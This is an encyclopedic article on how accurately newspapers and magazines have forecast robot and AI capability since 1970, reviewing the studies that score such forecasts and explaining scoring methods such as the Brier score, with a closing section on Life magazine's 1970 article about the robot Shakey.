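# The accuracy of popular media forecasts of robot and AI capability since the 1970s

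## Media forecasts, researchers' claims and measured results

Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters were forecasting what robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would soon be able to do before either was much of an industry. Many of these forecasts included dates, and many of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what researchers claimed at the time and how machines later performed when measured. The comparison here runs from 1970 to December 2026 and covers machines ranging from factory arms and chess programs to self-driving cars and the language models behind chatbots.

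A *media forecast* is a statement in a general newspaper, magazine or broadcast about what machines will be able to do or how widely people will use them. A scientist's prediction in a technical journal counts only once a newspaper prints it. Reports of what a robot has already done don't count, although readers often take them as forecasts.

### Four voices in one story

A single article can contain several forecasts, from people with different knowledge and motives. The *voice* of a forecast is its source, which can be the journalist, a quoted researcher, a company, or the headline, usually written by an editor.

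> ROBOT MAIDS FIVE YEARS AWAY
>
> Housework may soon be a thing of the past. In a university laboratory last week, a two-armed robot folded a towel in four minutes. "I'd expect a machine like this to manage a basket of laundry within ten years," said the engineer in charge. The firm that builds the arms plans to have a home model in the shops by 1990.

The opening sentence is the journalist's own forecast, which can't be proved wrong because it has no date or test. The second sentence only reports an event. The third gives a researcher's forecast with a ten-year *horizon* (the number of years between a forecast and the date it names). The engineer is predicting what a machine will be able to do, not whether anyone will own one. In the last sentence, the company, which has robots to sell, forecasts a product launch. A model could go on sale in 1990 without being able to fold anything. The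 headline writer applied the company's five-year horizon to a much broader claim than the company had made, and left out the researcher's ten-year horizon.

Each forecast therefore needs its own *resolution*, a decision, based on a stated test, about whether it came true. The headline's forecast could fail in 1990 while the engineer's still had five years left. Recording the whole story as one failed prediction would wrongly attribute the editor's mistake to the engineer.

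A single article can mix optimism with caution. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many published AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, describes a 1982 article in the business magazine *Fortune*. It opened with the question of whether AI researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". Most of the rest dealt with how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and Patrick Winston, the director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned in it that "romantic expectations" would end in disappointment. Muehlhauser guesses that the opening was just a hook. The attribution of a quoted forecast can also be disputed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, denied having made the famous forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970.

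### Demonstration, capability and deployment

The towel example in the invented story is a *demonstration*, a single or staged showing of a task that others may be unable to repeat elsewhere. *Capability* is what a machine can do under stated test conditions. *Deployment* is regular use outside the laboratory, counted in units, users, places or hours.

The demonstration of SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis, made it look more capable than it was. The user typed English questions and commands about a simulated table of toy blocks. In a long published dialogue, the program replied politely and correctly, even to questions about its own actions. AI students read extracts from that dialogue for decades. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that the dialogue had been carefully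 scripted and that the program never worked reliably, even on blocks.

Reliability explains much of the gap between demonstrations and household use. A robot that folds 95% of items correctly will very probably succeed with one towel in front of a reporter. If its errors are independent, however, it has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of folding a basket of twenty items without a mistake. To get nine baskets in ten entirely right, it would need to succeed on about 99.5% of items. Household use also depends on price, repairs, safety rules and whether people want the robot. A journalist who forecast laundry-folding robots in 1985 might therefore have predicted the first demonstration to within a year but misjudged their arrival in homes by decades.

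Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Haigh considers Simon's forecasts of that year spectacular overestimates. Muehlhauser thinks people who repeat the line exaggerate it, because in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep an economic advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, handling rough surroundings and serving customers face to face. The two readings are compatible, because no machine of 1980 came near the capability Simon predicted, but his forecast of deployment was much more modest and has proved far more accurate.

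California makes roughly this distinction in its permits for self-driving cars. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 36 companies with permits to test with a driver aboard and six that have received permits to test without one. It names Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. A forecast that "companies will have driverless cars on the road" could be true or false depending on which permit the forecaster had in mind.

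### The yardsticks and what they miss

Forecasts of robot numbers can be checked against the standard figures, which are published by the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the number in operation rose 9% to 5 million. The number in operation is an estimate. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, explains that outside Japan the federation adds up twelve years of installations and assumes that every robot is retired after exactly twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that fifteen years might be more accurate, while some of the newer cheap robots may last less than five, so the total could be too high or too low. Some suppliers also report shipments instead of installations, so the figures may include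 robots that are still in warehouses.

Robot counts depend on how robots are defined. The federation counts a robot as industrial only if it is a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement. A wheeled warehouse carrier usually has no arm, so it counts as a service robot. If an arm is mounted on it, the arm is counted in the industrial statistics and the carrier in the service statistics. IFR (2026) puts shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Older forecasts are harder to check because the federation's database starts in 1993 at the earliest, and the Japanese series breaks between 2000 and 2001, when Japan's figures moved to international definitions. The counts also don't measure what robots can do, so five million factory arms are no evidence for a forecast of robot butlers. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid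 hype is tested* (2026) contrasted the record total with a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids that attract headlines.

Contests set a task and a date. They are harder to manipulate than demonstrations because rivals and judges are watching and failures happen in public. But entrants know the task beforehand and can build a machine only for that course or set of pictures. A single win is also weak evidence that the machine will perform reliably afterwards.

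Game ratings draw on many more trials. Under the Elo system, which chess players use, someone rated *D* points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points, so a lead of 200 points means about 76%. A rating is relative to the other players in the pool and measures skill at only one game. According to a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers were convinced that they could isolate the principles behind all intelligent behavior in chess and then apply them elsewhere.

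One measure of a supervised machine is how often a person has to take over. The best-known figures come from California, which from 2014 required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report every *disengagement*, meaning a takeover because the technology failed or the situation looked unsafe. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. The same software will need fewer takeovers on quiet suburban streets than downtown, so a company's rate depends partly on where it tests. The reports also excluded simulation, testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, so they left out a company's most mature operations. In April 2026 the state abolished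 disengagement reports. According to the California State Assembly briefing, companies now report other events, including "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or haul it away.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare machines. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports problems with benchmarks raised at a 2019 workshop at Stanford University. Developers who work on a single dataset can fit their system to its quirks, which overstates progress. Researchers also replace easy benchmarks with harder ones, so no single score can be used to track progress across the decades. Christopher Potts, a speaker at the workshop, noted that comparisons with people often underestimate human ability, and that systems with high scores on a narrow task often fail when someone makes the examples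 slightly awkward. Another speaker, Mohsen Bayati, said that many medical methods that had looked promising in publications spread slowly because their good scores did not reflect real-world constraints.

Comparison with paid human work comes closest to what a newspaper reader probably means by a machine "doing a job". Evaluators take assignments that clients have paid people to do, give the same brief to a machine, and ask judges whether the result is at least as good. This still favors work that can be described in a written brief and delivered as a file, and it leaves out the phone calls in which clients change what they want. If a machine does four jobs in ten to a professional standard, the employer also has to pay someone to identify those four, and the comparison often leaves out that cost.

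### The years from 1970 to 2026

*Human-level AI* is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. An *AI winter* is a period when interest in AI and funding for it fall after the field fails to meet expectations. The phrase became known through a 1984 panel of worried researchers.

In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of the field thought human-level AI might take only a few decades, and press coverage in 1970 still reflected that optimism as it was ending. Funding then became scarcer at some of the leading laboratories. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report in 1973, and in the United States, Congress limited the Defense Department's research agency, later known as DARPA, to work with a direct military use. The early 1980s brought a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a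 narrow task, with funding from the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain. The boom collapsed in the late 1980s, and the slump that followed, usually counted as the second AI winter, lasted about two decades. Enthusiasm returned with deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simulated neurons on large amounts of data. This revival is usually dated to 2012, when a network named AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The chatbot ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass public from late 2022 and contributed to a boom that was still under way in 2026.

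In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues against calling the 1970s an AI winter. Membership in the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. In Haigh's account, funding cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, whose staff were also the people most likely to write memoirs of the period. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so the figures don't disprove the cuts, but they make it risky to assume that journalists in the 1970s were covering a shrinking field.

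### The trouble with famous failures

Most people who know about past AI forecasts know the failures, because writers collect failures. But a list of failures cannot show how often the press was wrong. Suppose the press in each of two countries prints 1,000 forecasts about robots, and 200 turn out wrong in one country and 800 in the other. A writer could find twenty embarrassing examples in either country, and the two lists would look much the same. Measuring the error rate also requires the forecasts that came true and a rule for scoring them.

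Even a deliberate collection of forecasts can be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a set of 65 dated forecasts of human-level AI came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. He said the set might be a "heavily biased sample" because most of the entries had been easy to find. It contained only three individual forecasts from the years 1971 to 1992. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty. The confident forecasts that are often quoted were by then a minority view, at least among the specialists who answered.

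Anthologies of bad predictions tend to leave out cautious journalism. They omit, for example, a 1984 *Fortune* article that returned to expert systems and judged that some of the grander things their promoters described were "years and years away". The anthologies also include few *missed developments*, advances that happened but that forecasters did not predict or predicted for much later, because there is no article to quote when nobody made a forecast.

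The ways around this problem all involve choosing the forecasters before looking at the results. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Arb Research examined predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen partly because their fame did not depend on having been right. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Neither project sampled the press. A similar study of newspapers would choose the newspapers and years first, then include every forecast they printed, even the dull ones.

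## How hype and forecast accuracy are measured

*Hype* means claims or expectations that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Measuring it requires comparing the claims with that evidence, but studies of press coverage usually record only the claims. Accuracy is a separate question, because a forecast made without good grounds can still come true and a careful one can fail because a company runs out of money.

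### Optimism in the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured the mood of AI coverage in the New York Times from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. From more than 3 million articles, they kept over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked any specific hopes or fears it expressed, such as better healthcare or loss of control over machines. The researchers averaged the ratings and divided the number of AI articles by the total the newspaper published that year, so that an increase in news overall would not look like growing excitement about AI.

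Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones over the thirty years. Coverage fell after 1987, reached its low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, as both optimistic and pessimistic articles increased. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988. Many of the later articles that workers put in this category described past disappointments.

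The ratings are less reliable than the size of the sample suggests. Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph concerned AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a particular hope or fear if a single worker said it did. When they checked this rule on fears about military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs counted did not express the fear. Requiring two votes would have removed these false positives but lost 41% of the genuine cases. The method also doesn't extend back to the 1970s, because for 1956 to 1986 they had only short summaries of articles. Only 40 of those summaries mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977.

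None of this shows whether the Times was right. A paragraph's attitude depends on both how much the writer expects machines to do and whether the writer likes the prospect. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2010 article in which experts expect smart machines to tutor students, assist surgeons and drive cars safely "someday", and a 2014 article about scientists who fear that AI will displace workers permanently and put robots in charge of fighting. The first is hopeful and the second is gloomy, but both assume very capable machines. If progress had stopped in 2014, both would have overestimated the technology. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, so some of the gloomiest coverage also assumed the most powerful technology.

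The rise in coverage after 2009 could have been hype or a fair response to real advances in neural networks. Tone ratings can't distinguish between the two, because the workers who rated the paragraphs never compared them with what machines could do at the time.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Since 1995, the technology research and advisory company Gartner has published the *hype cycle*, a curve of expectations for a new technology over time. A breakthrough or product launch (the "innovation trigger") draws attention to the technology, and publicity raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". Early products disappoint, and interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". Companies that persist gradually learn what the technology is good for (the "slope of enlightenment"), and mainstream customers then buy it (the "plateau of productivity"). Each year Gartner's analysts place technologies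 along the curve and estimate how many years each needs to reach the plateau.

Many people in the technology business recognize the pattern described by the hype cycle, but it is hard to test. The curve's vertical axis has no unit, and analysts place technologies on the curve by judgment. If a technology slumps and never recovers, a defender of the curve can say that it is still in the trough. For a fair test, researchers would choose the technologies before anyone knew their fate, track a yearly measure such as the number of newspaper articles or the amount of investment, and count how many technologies peaked, fell and partly recovered.

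Fast and Horvitz's figures allow a crude version of this test for AI alone. Coverage fell after 1987 and reached its low in 1995, which is consistent with the curve. But the steep rise came fourteen years after the low, with no sign of a plateau by 2016. The figures also probably don't follow a single technology. The keywords most closely tied to AI articles included speech and space weapons in the late 1980s, and driverless vehicles and computer vision after 2010. An analyst could fit either one long cycle or several short ones to the same numbers.

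### Forecasts that nobody can score

Studies of accuracy start with individual forecasts, many of which have to be excluded immediately. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that he could learn little from them, partly because of vague wording. In 1964, for example, a forecaster expected automation to advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody in 2000 could have judged whether this was correct, because the forecast didn't specify how many robot services counted as "many" or whether a chess computer would count as a "high-IQ" machine.

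Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each one even odds, but a terrible one if they gave each one 90%. A high score means little without a baseline, because a forecaster who sticks to easy predictions will do well. Muehlhauser would therefore like to know how a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions, but the information for that comparison is rarely available.

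Researchers therefore score only the forecasts that are specific enough to check, and they have to decide for themselves what counts as coming true.

### Sales as a test

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used sales to measure the accuracy of forecasts in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. In each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, the magazine's editors consulted technical experts and named ten emerging technologies that they expected to have a "profound impact on the economy" soon. Funk reasoned that such an impact should show up as a large market and looked up the technologies' sales, mostly for 2015.

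Four of the forty picks had passed $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Eight were between $1 billion and $10 billion, seven between $100 million and $1 billion, and fourteen below $100 million. Funk left out the other seven, including mechatronics and "untangling code", because he found no sales data for them and judged the terms too vague or broad.

Some of Funk's search terms favored the magazine. He searched for "big data" instead of "data mining" and "smart grid" instead of "power grid control", and both picks were among the four successes. One objection to a sales test is that a technology can matter a great deal without having its own market, because people get it free or as part of another product. Funk considered a version of this objection and rejected it, arguing that his searches would have turned up articles about any large indirect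 effect.

Funk's verdicts on language and machine learning look the most dated in 2026. He put natural language processing, a 2001 pick, at $1 billion to $5 billion. Chatbots clearly process natural language, so that pick would almost certainly exceed $10 billion now. "Universal translation", from the 2004 list, was one of the seven he left unscored. Phones can now translate between dozens of languages, usually for free, so it was a good forecast of capability, though it might still fail a test based on sales.

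"Bayesian machine learning", also from 2004 and also unscored, is harder to judge. Bayesian methods revise probabilities as new data arrive, while the systems that dominated the field after 2012 were mostly neural networks trained in other ways. A strict judge would say the editors picked the wrong kind of machine learning, though a generous one would credit them with seeing that machine learning would matter.

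Funk anticipated the complaint that he had judged the forecasts too early. He replied that a forecast that takes more than ten or fifteen years to come true is of little use to people deciding what to fund. That is reasonable, and the magazine did say "soon", but it means his 2015 figures count slow successes as failures.

Unusually, Funk also looked for technologies the magazine had missed. He found eight that had not taken off by 2003, had markets above $10 billion by 2015 and had never appeared on its lists. Smartphones had the largest market, at $400 billion, followed by cloud computing, the internet of things (everyday objects with network connections) and tablet computers. The others were social networking, financial technology, e-books and wearable devices.

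These misses make it possible to calculate both *precision*, the share of forecasts that came true, and *recall*, the share of important developments that somebody forecast. With $10 billion as the test, the magazine's precision was 4 out of 33 scored picks, or 12%. Its recall was at most 4 out of 12, or 33%, because Funk didn't claim to have found every miss. A newspaper that printed only one very safe forecast a year would have high precision but very low recall.

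Misses are harder to count than failures, because someone has to list the important developments afterward. Funk took his list from the business press, and some of the entries are debatable. He dates smartphones from the 2007 iPhone, although people were already reading email on their phones before then. He counts cloud computing as one of the magazine's misses, but counts distributed storage, which he equates with cloud storage, as one of its successes.

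### Panels of experts

Other researchers have asked experts to judge forecasts of capability, because most can't be checked against sales figures. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, used a panel to rate 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000 in a 1967 book. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges independently scored each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best rated, and human hibernation among the worst. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and disagreed most about the ambiguous ones.

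Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. He cites a shorter list in the same book of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener offered even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favor mean a probability of 5/6, or 83%, so they should have given every forecast on the main list a higher probability than that. Since 45% of the forecasts on the main list were accurate, they were badly overconfident.

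Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much more favorable result. They collected forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. One source, a 1996 article in the popular magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, supplied 20 forecasts. The others included a policy report, an Army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. After merging duplicates, they had 81 statements.

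Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, the technology had gone on sale, entered even experimental use, or reached level 8 on a nine-level maturity scale anywhere in the developed world. Engineers and procurement officials use this scale, and level 8 means that developers have built an actual system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations. Kott and Perconti did not require wide adoption because armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics.

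Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, giving partial credit to forecasts that were half right. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best. The mean accuracy was 0.76. It was 0.87 for the 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, and 0.65 for the 43 about physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles. According to Kott and Perconti, Albright had found a similar divide: about 80% of computer and communication forecasts were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. These results give newspaper readers a reason to trust forecasts about software more than forecasts about machines that have to move things.

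Part of the gap in the military study may come from how Kott and Perconti built their list of forecasts. One physical forecast, from the novel and *U.S. News*, was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. Another, from a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. These two forecasts could hardly both be right, and the list contains a similar pair on electromagnetic guns. Both pairs belong to the category of weapons fired at visible targets, which had the lowest accuracy, 0.50.

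The overall figure also depends on how Kott and Perconti counted successes. Accuracy rises to 81% if every statement that was at least half right counts, and to 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising line of research. The assessors worked at least two years before the deadline and used only public sources. Kott and Perconti had also turned hedged forecasts ("it is possible, if research succeeds") into flat assertions. They chose not to compare the five sources, so the study gives no separate score for the magazine article.

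They also consider it a profound limitation that their study, like the rest of the field, does not count the developments that forecasters failed to predict. Failing to foresee a new weapon, for example, may leave an army in as much trouble as preparing for one that never arrives.

### Getting the year right

A forecast for 2020 that comes true in 2003 passes the readiness test, even though it would have misled a reader who planned around 2020. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, measured how close events came to their predicted dates. As Kott and Perconti describe the rule, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. The margin was a year and a half for a five-year forecast and six years for a twenty-year forecast. Even with the wider margin,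 only 14% of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter ones.

The difference between scoring timing and scoring readiness explains much of the apparent conflict between the 14% figure and Kott and Perconti's 76%. A 1996 forecast about 2020 has a horizon of 24 years and a margin of 7.2 years, so to pass on timing, the event would have to happen between late 2012 and early 2027. If the forecast was for a robot scout vehicle and an army first tried one out in 2005, it would fail on timing because the vehicle arrived too early, but it would pass on readiness.

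New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that a team working for the U.S. Defense Department first checked 310 forecasts, then later extracted 2,279 from 300 documents and managed to verify 1,055 of those forecasts. The documents came from universities, companies, governments and other public sources, so the results apply only indirectly to newspapers.

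Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numbers, such as those that extend a trend, were the most accurate overall. Forecasts that drew on experts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, and Fye and colleagues infer that experts are better at predicting whether something will occur than when. A journalist who quotes a good researcher may therefore pass on a sound idea with an unreliable date.

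Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long something would take, and that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest. Both results go against the common view of robot forecasts, and the team could not explain the greater accuracy from their data. New Space Economy reports that six of the eight forecasting methods the team tested did better than random guessing. Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing, and it is hard to define a random guess about the future of technology.

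### Experts and everyone else

A central question in judging the press is whether researchers forecast better than journalists, and for several years *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to answer it. Armstrong and Sotala reduced 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to a single year each, then compared the 62 they classed as expert with the 33 they classed as non-expert. Both groups favored dates 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign of experts adding anything. They also found little support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

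Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument, and they agreed that this was a mistake. As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote *Life* magazine's 1970 article on a robot, counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups.

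Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual background:

| Forecaster | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working directly on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on very small numbers, as Armstrong warned. The people with no connection to the field were the most cautious, and the researchers trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic. This is weak evidence against the view that outsiders are excitable and scientists are sober.

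Correcting the spreadsheet does not address the objection to the sample itself. Muehlhauser found a later version of the collection too narrow and cited the way it was gathered. The predictions were collected by contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. One of the institute's founders belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists who made many of the predictions, and the institute had created the website that published most of the 2011–2012 interviews. People with friends in mainstream machine learning might have collected different predictions.

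AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases toward early dates in AI forecasts: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The second bias would affect newspapers as much as journals.

Even with a clean sample, Armstrong and Sotala's method would have compared how far ahead predictions placed human-level AI, not how accurate they were. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, whoever had made it, and predictions with later dates could not yet be checked.

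### Brooks scores himself

Rodney Brooks, who has founded companies that make household and warehouse robots, reviews his predictions every year, which most forecasters never do. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions with dates, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every January until 2050. He complained that pundits were making wild claims about AI with no responsibility for being right or wrong.

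Each prediction carries one or more labels. "BY 2021" means that something will happen by that year. "NET 2021" ("no earlier than") means that it won't happen before then. "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means that it won't happen before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window. Under the scoring rules in Brooks (2020), a BY date is correct if the event happens in time, and a NET date is correct if the event has not happened before that year begins.

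A "no earlier than" (NET) date without a BY date can fail only if the event happens sooner than forecast, so the prediction counts as correct even if the event never happens. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 review, Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but expects to mark them as "not wrong" when those years come. NET dates work well as bets against hype, because they fail if the enthusiasts are right, but they are much less informative about when a technology will arrive.

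Around the start of 2025, Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for results that look like what people had promised but work differently. His main example is the driverless taxi that still relies on remote staff who can intervene. Brooks wants credit for having said that the promised version would take longer. Readers who ignored this distinction would overstate what the machine can do, but the distinction also lets a forecaster decide after the event what the forecast was about.

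In the 2026 review he also bent the rules in the other direction, counting taxis with remote help when he checked a forecast about service in fifty cities, and concluded that his date was still safe. He settled seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028 ahead of time. Most of those calls look safe, but settling them early leaves no room for surprises before the deadline.

Brooks is judging competitors as well as himself. In the same review he contrasts the taxis' remote staff with his own company's warehouse robots, which, he writes, "just work". Other self-assessments also give reason for caution. According to the futurist blog Hinesight, its author and colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67% accurate, and Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were entirely correct and only 3% wrong. Albright's outside panel judged fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts correct.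 The self-graded scores are higher, as one would expect if forecasters grade themselves generously, but the forecasts were different, so the gap doesn't measure that bias. Brooks does, however, keep the original wording and dates of his predictions online, so anyone who disagrees with his marks can redo them.

Brooks's newer predictions avoid some of the trouble with dates. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) makes five predictions about whether certain things will happen between 2026 and 2035, not when.

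### Scoring an invented forecast

Suppose a 1990 newspaper article gives 80% odds that "a machine that can clean an office building overnight" will exist by 2000. In 1999, engineers test a prototype for several months in a working office building, and it does the job. A company starts selling a product in 2004, and annual sales reach $300 million by 2015.

The forecast is entirely true by Kott and Perconti's readiness test, because the machine was in experimental use before the deadline. The forecast would probably have failed if the engineers had only shown the machine cleaning a mock-up in their laboratory, since a laboratory prototype usually falls short of level 8.

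Under Fye and colleagues' rule, the horizon is ten years and the margin is three, so the event has to happen between 1997 and 2003. The prototype falls within that window, but the product misses it by a year. The article doesn't make clear which one the journalist meant. The forecast fails Funk's test either way, because sales of $300 million are far below the required $10 billion, although the journalist never promised large sales.

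The 80% also deserves a score. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25 every time. The newspaper's 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the prototype counts, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if only a product on sale by 2000 counts. Calculating a Brier score therefore requires a resolution rule, which defines what counts as the forecast coming true.

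| Test | What has to happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness (Kott and Perconti) | Level 8, on sale or in experimental use by 2000 | True |
| Timing (Fye and colleagues), prototype counted | Event between 1997 and 2003 | True |
| Timing (Fye and colleagues), product counted | Event between 1997 and 2003 | False |
| Sales (Funk) | More than $10 billion in 2015 | False |
| Brier score, prototype counted | Prototype by 2000 | 0.04, very good |
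| Brier score, product counted | Product on sale by 2000 | 0.64, worse than a coin toss |

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but publishes *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. A journalist who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 for writing 80% and 0.20 for writing "certain". Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Counting hits and misses lacks this property because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit.

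The Brier score can quantify Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence. If they had assigned a probability of 92.5% to each of the 100 innovations and 45 had come true, their average score would have been about 0.47. Even at 83%, it would have been about 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to every innovation.

The score of a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgment, since someone who gives 80% odds should be wrong one time in five. To check a newspaper's judgment, a researcher would need dozens of its forecasts with odds attached, to see whether about 80% of the ones given 80% odds came true.

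## Life magazine and the robot Shakey, 1970

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. Darrach described Shakey as a machine with a mind of its own and quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Writers on AI hype often cite the article. Its claims about Shakey are unusually easy to check because SRI's researchers wrote detailed reports for the agencies that paid for the robot.

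### How Shakey worked

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range finder on top and wire "whiskers" around the edge that detected collisions. It had no arm and could move objects only by pushing them. A computer in another room ran the main programs, receiving pictures from the robot and sending it commands by radio.

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints reports in which the team described how much it had simplified the robot's surroundings. The objects were flat-sided boxes and wedges painted red, gray or white, which helped the camera distinguish their faces. Overhead fluorescent lights nearly eliminated shadows, and the floor tiles had no visible markings. The team called its first step toward general-purpose vision "very small indeed".

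The robot's best-known planning program, STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), used a list of logical statements about the rooms, doors and boxes. Each action came with conditions that had to be true before the robot could perform it, statements to delete from the list afterward, and statements to add. *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, a report to NASA by Raphael, Duda and colleagues on the year to October 1971, gives the example of a typed instruction to block a certain doorway with a certain box. The blocking action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, but the robot is two rooms away. STRIPS therefore searches for an action that would put the robot there. It finds "go through a door", which requires the robot to be next to the door, and keeps working backward until all the remaining conditions are already true. The plan has five actions: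 go to the first door, go through it, go to the second door, go through that, and push the box into place.

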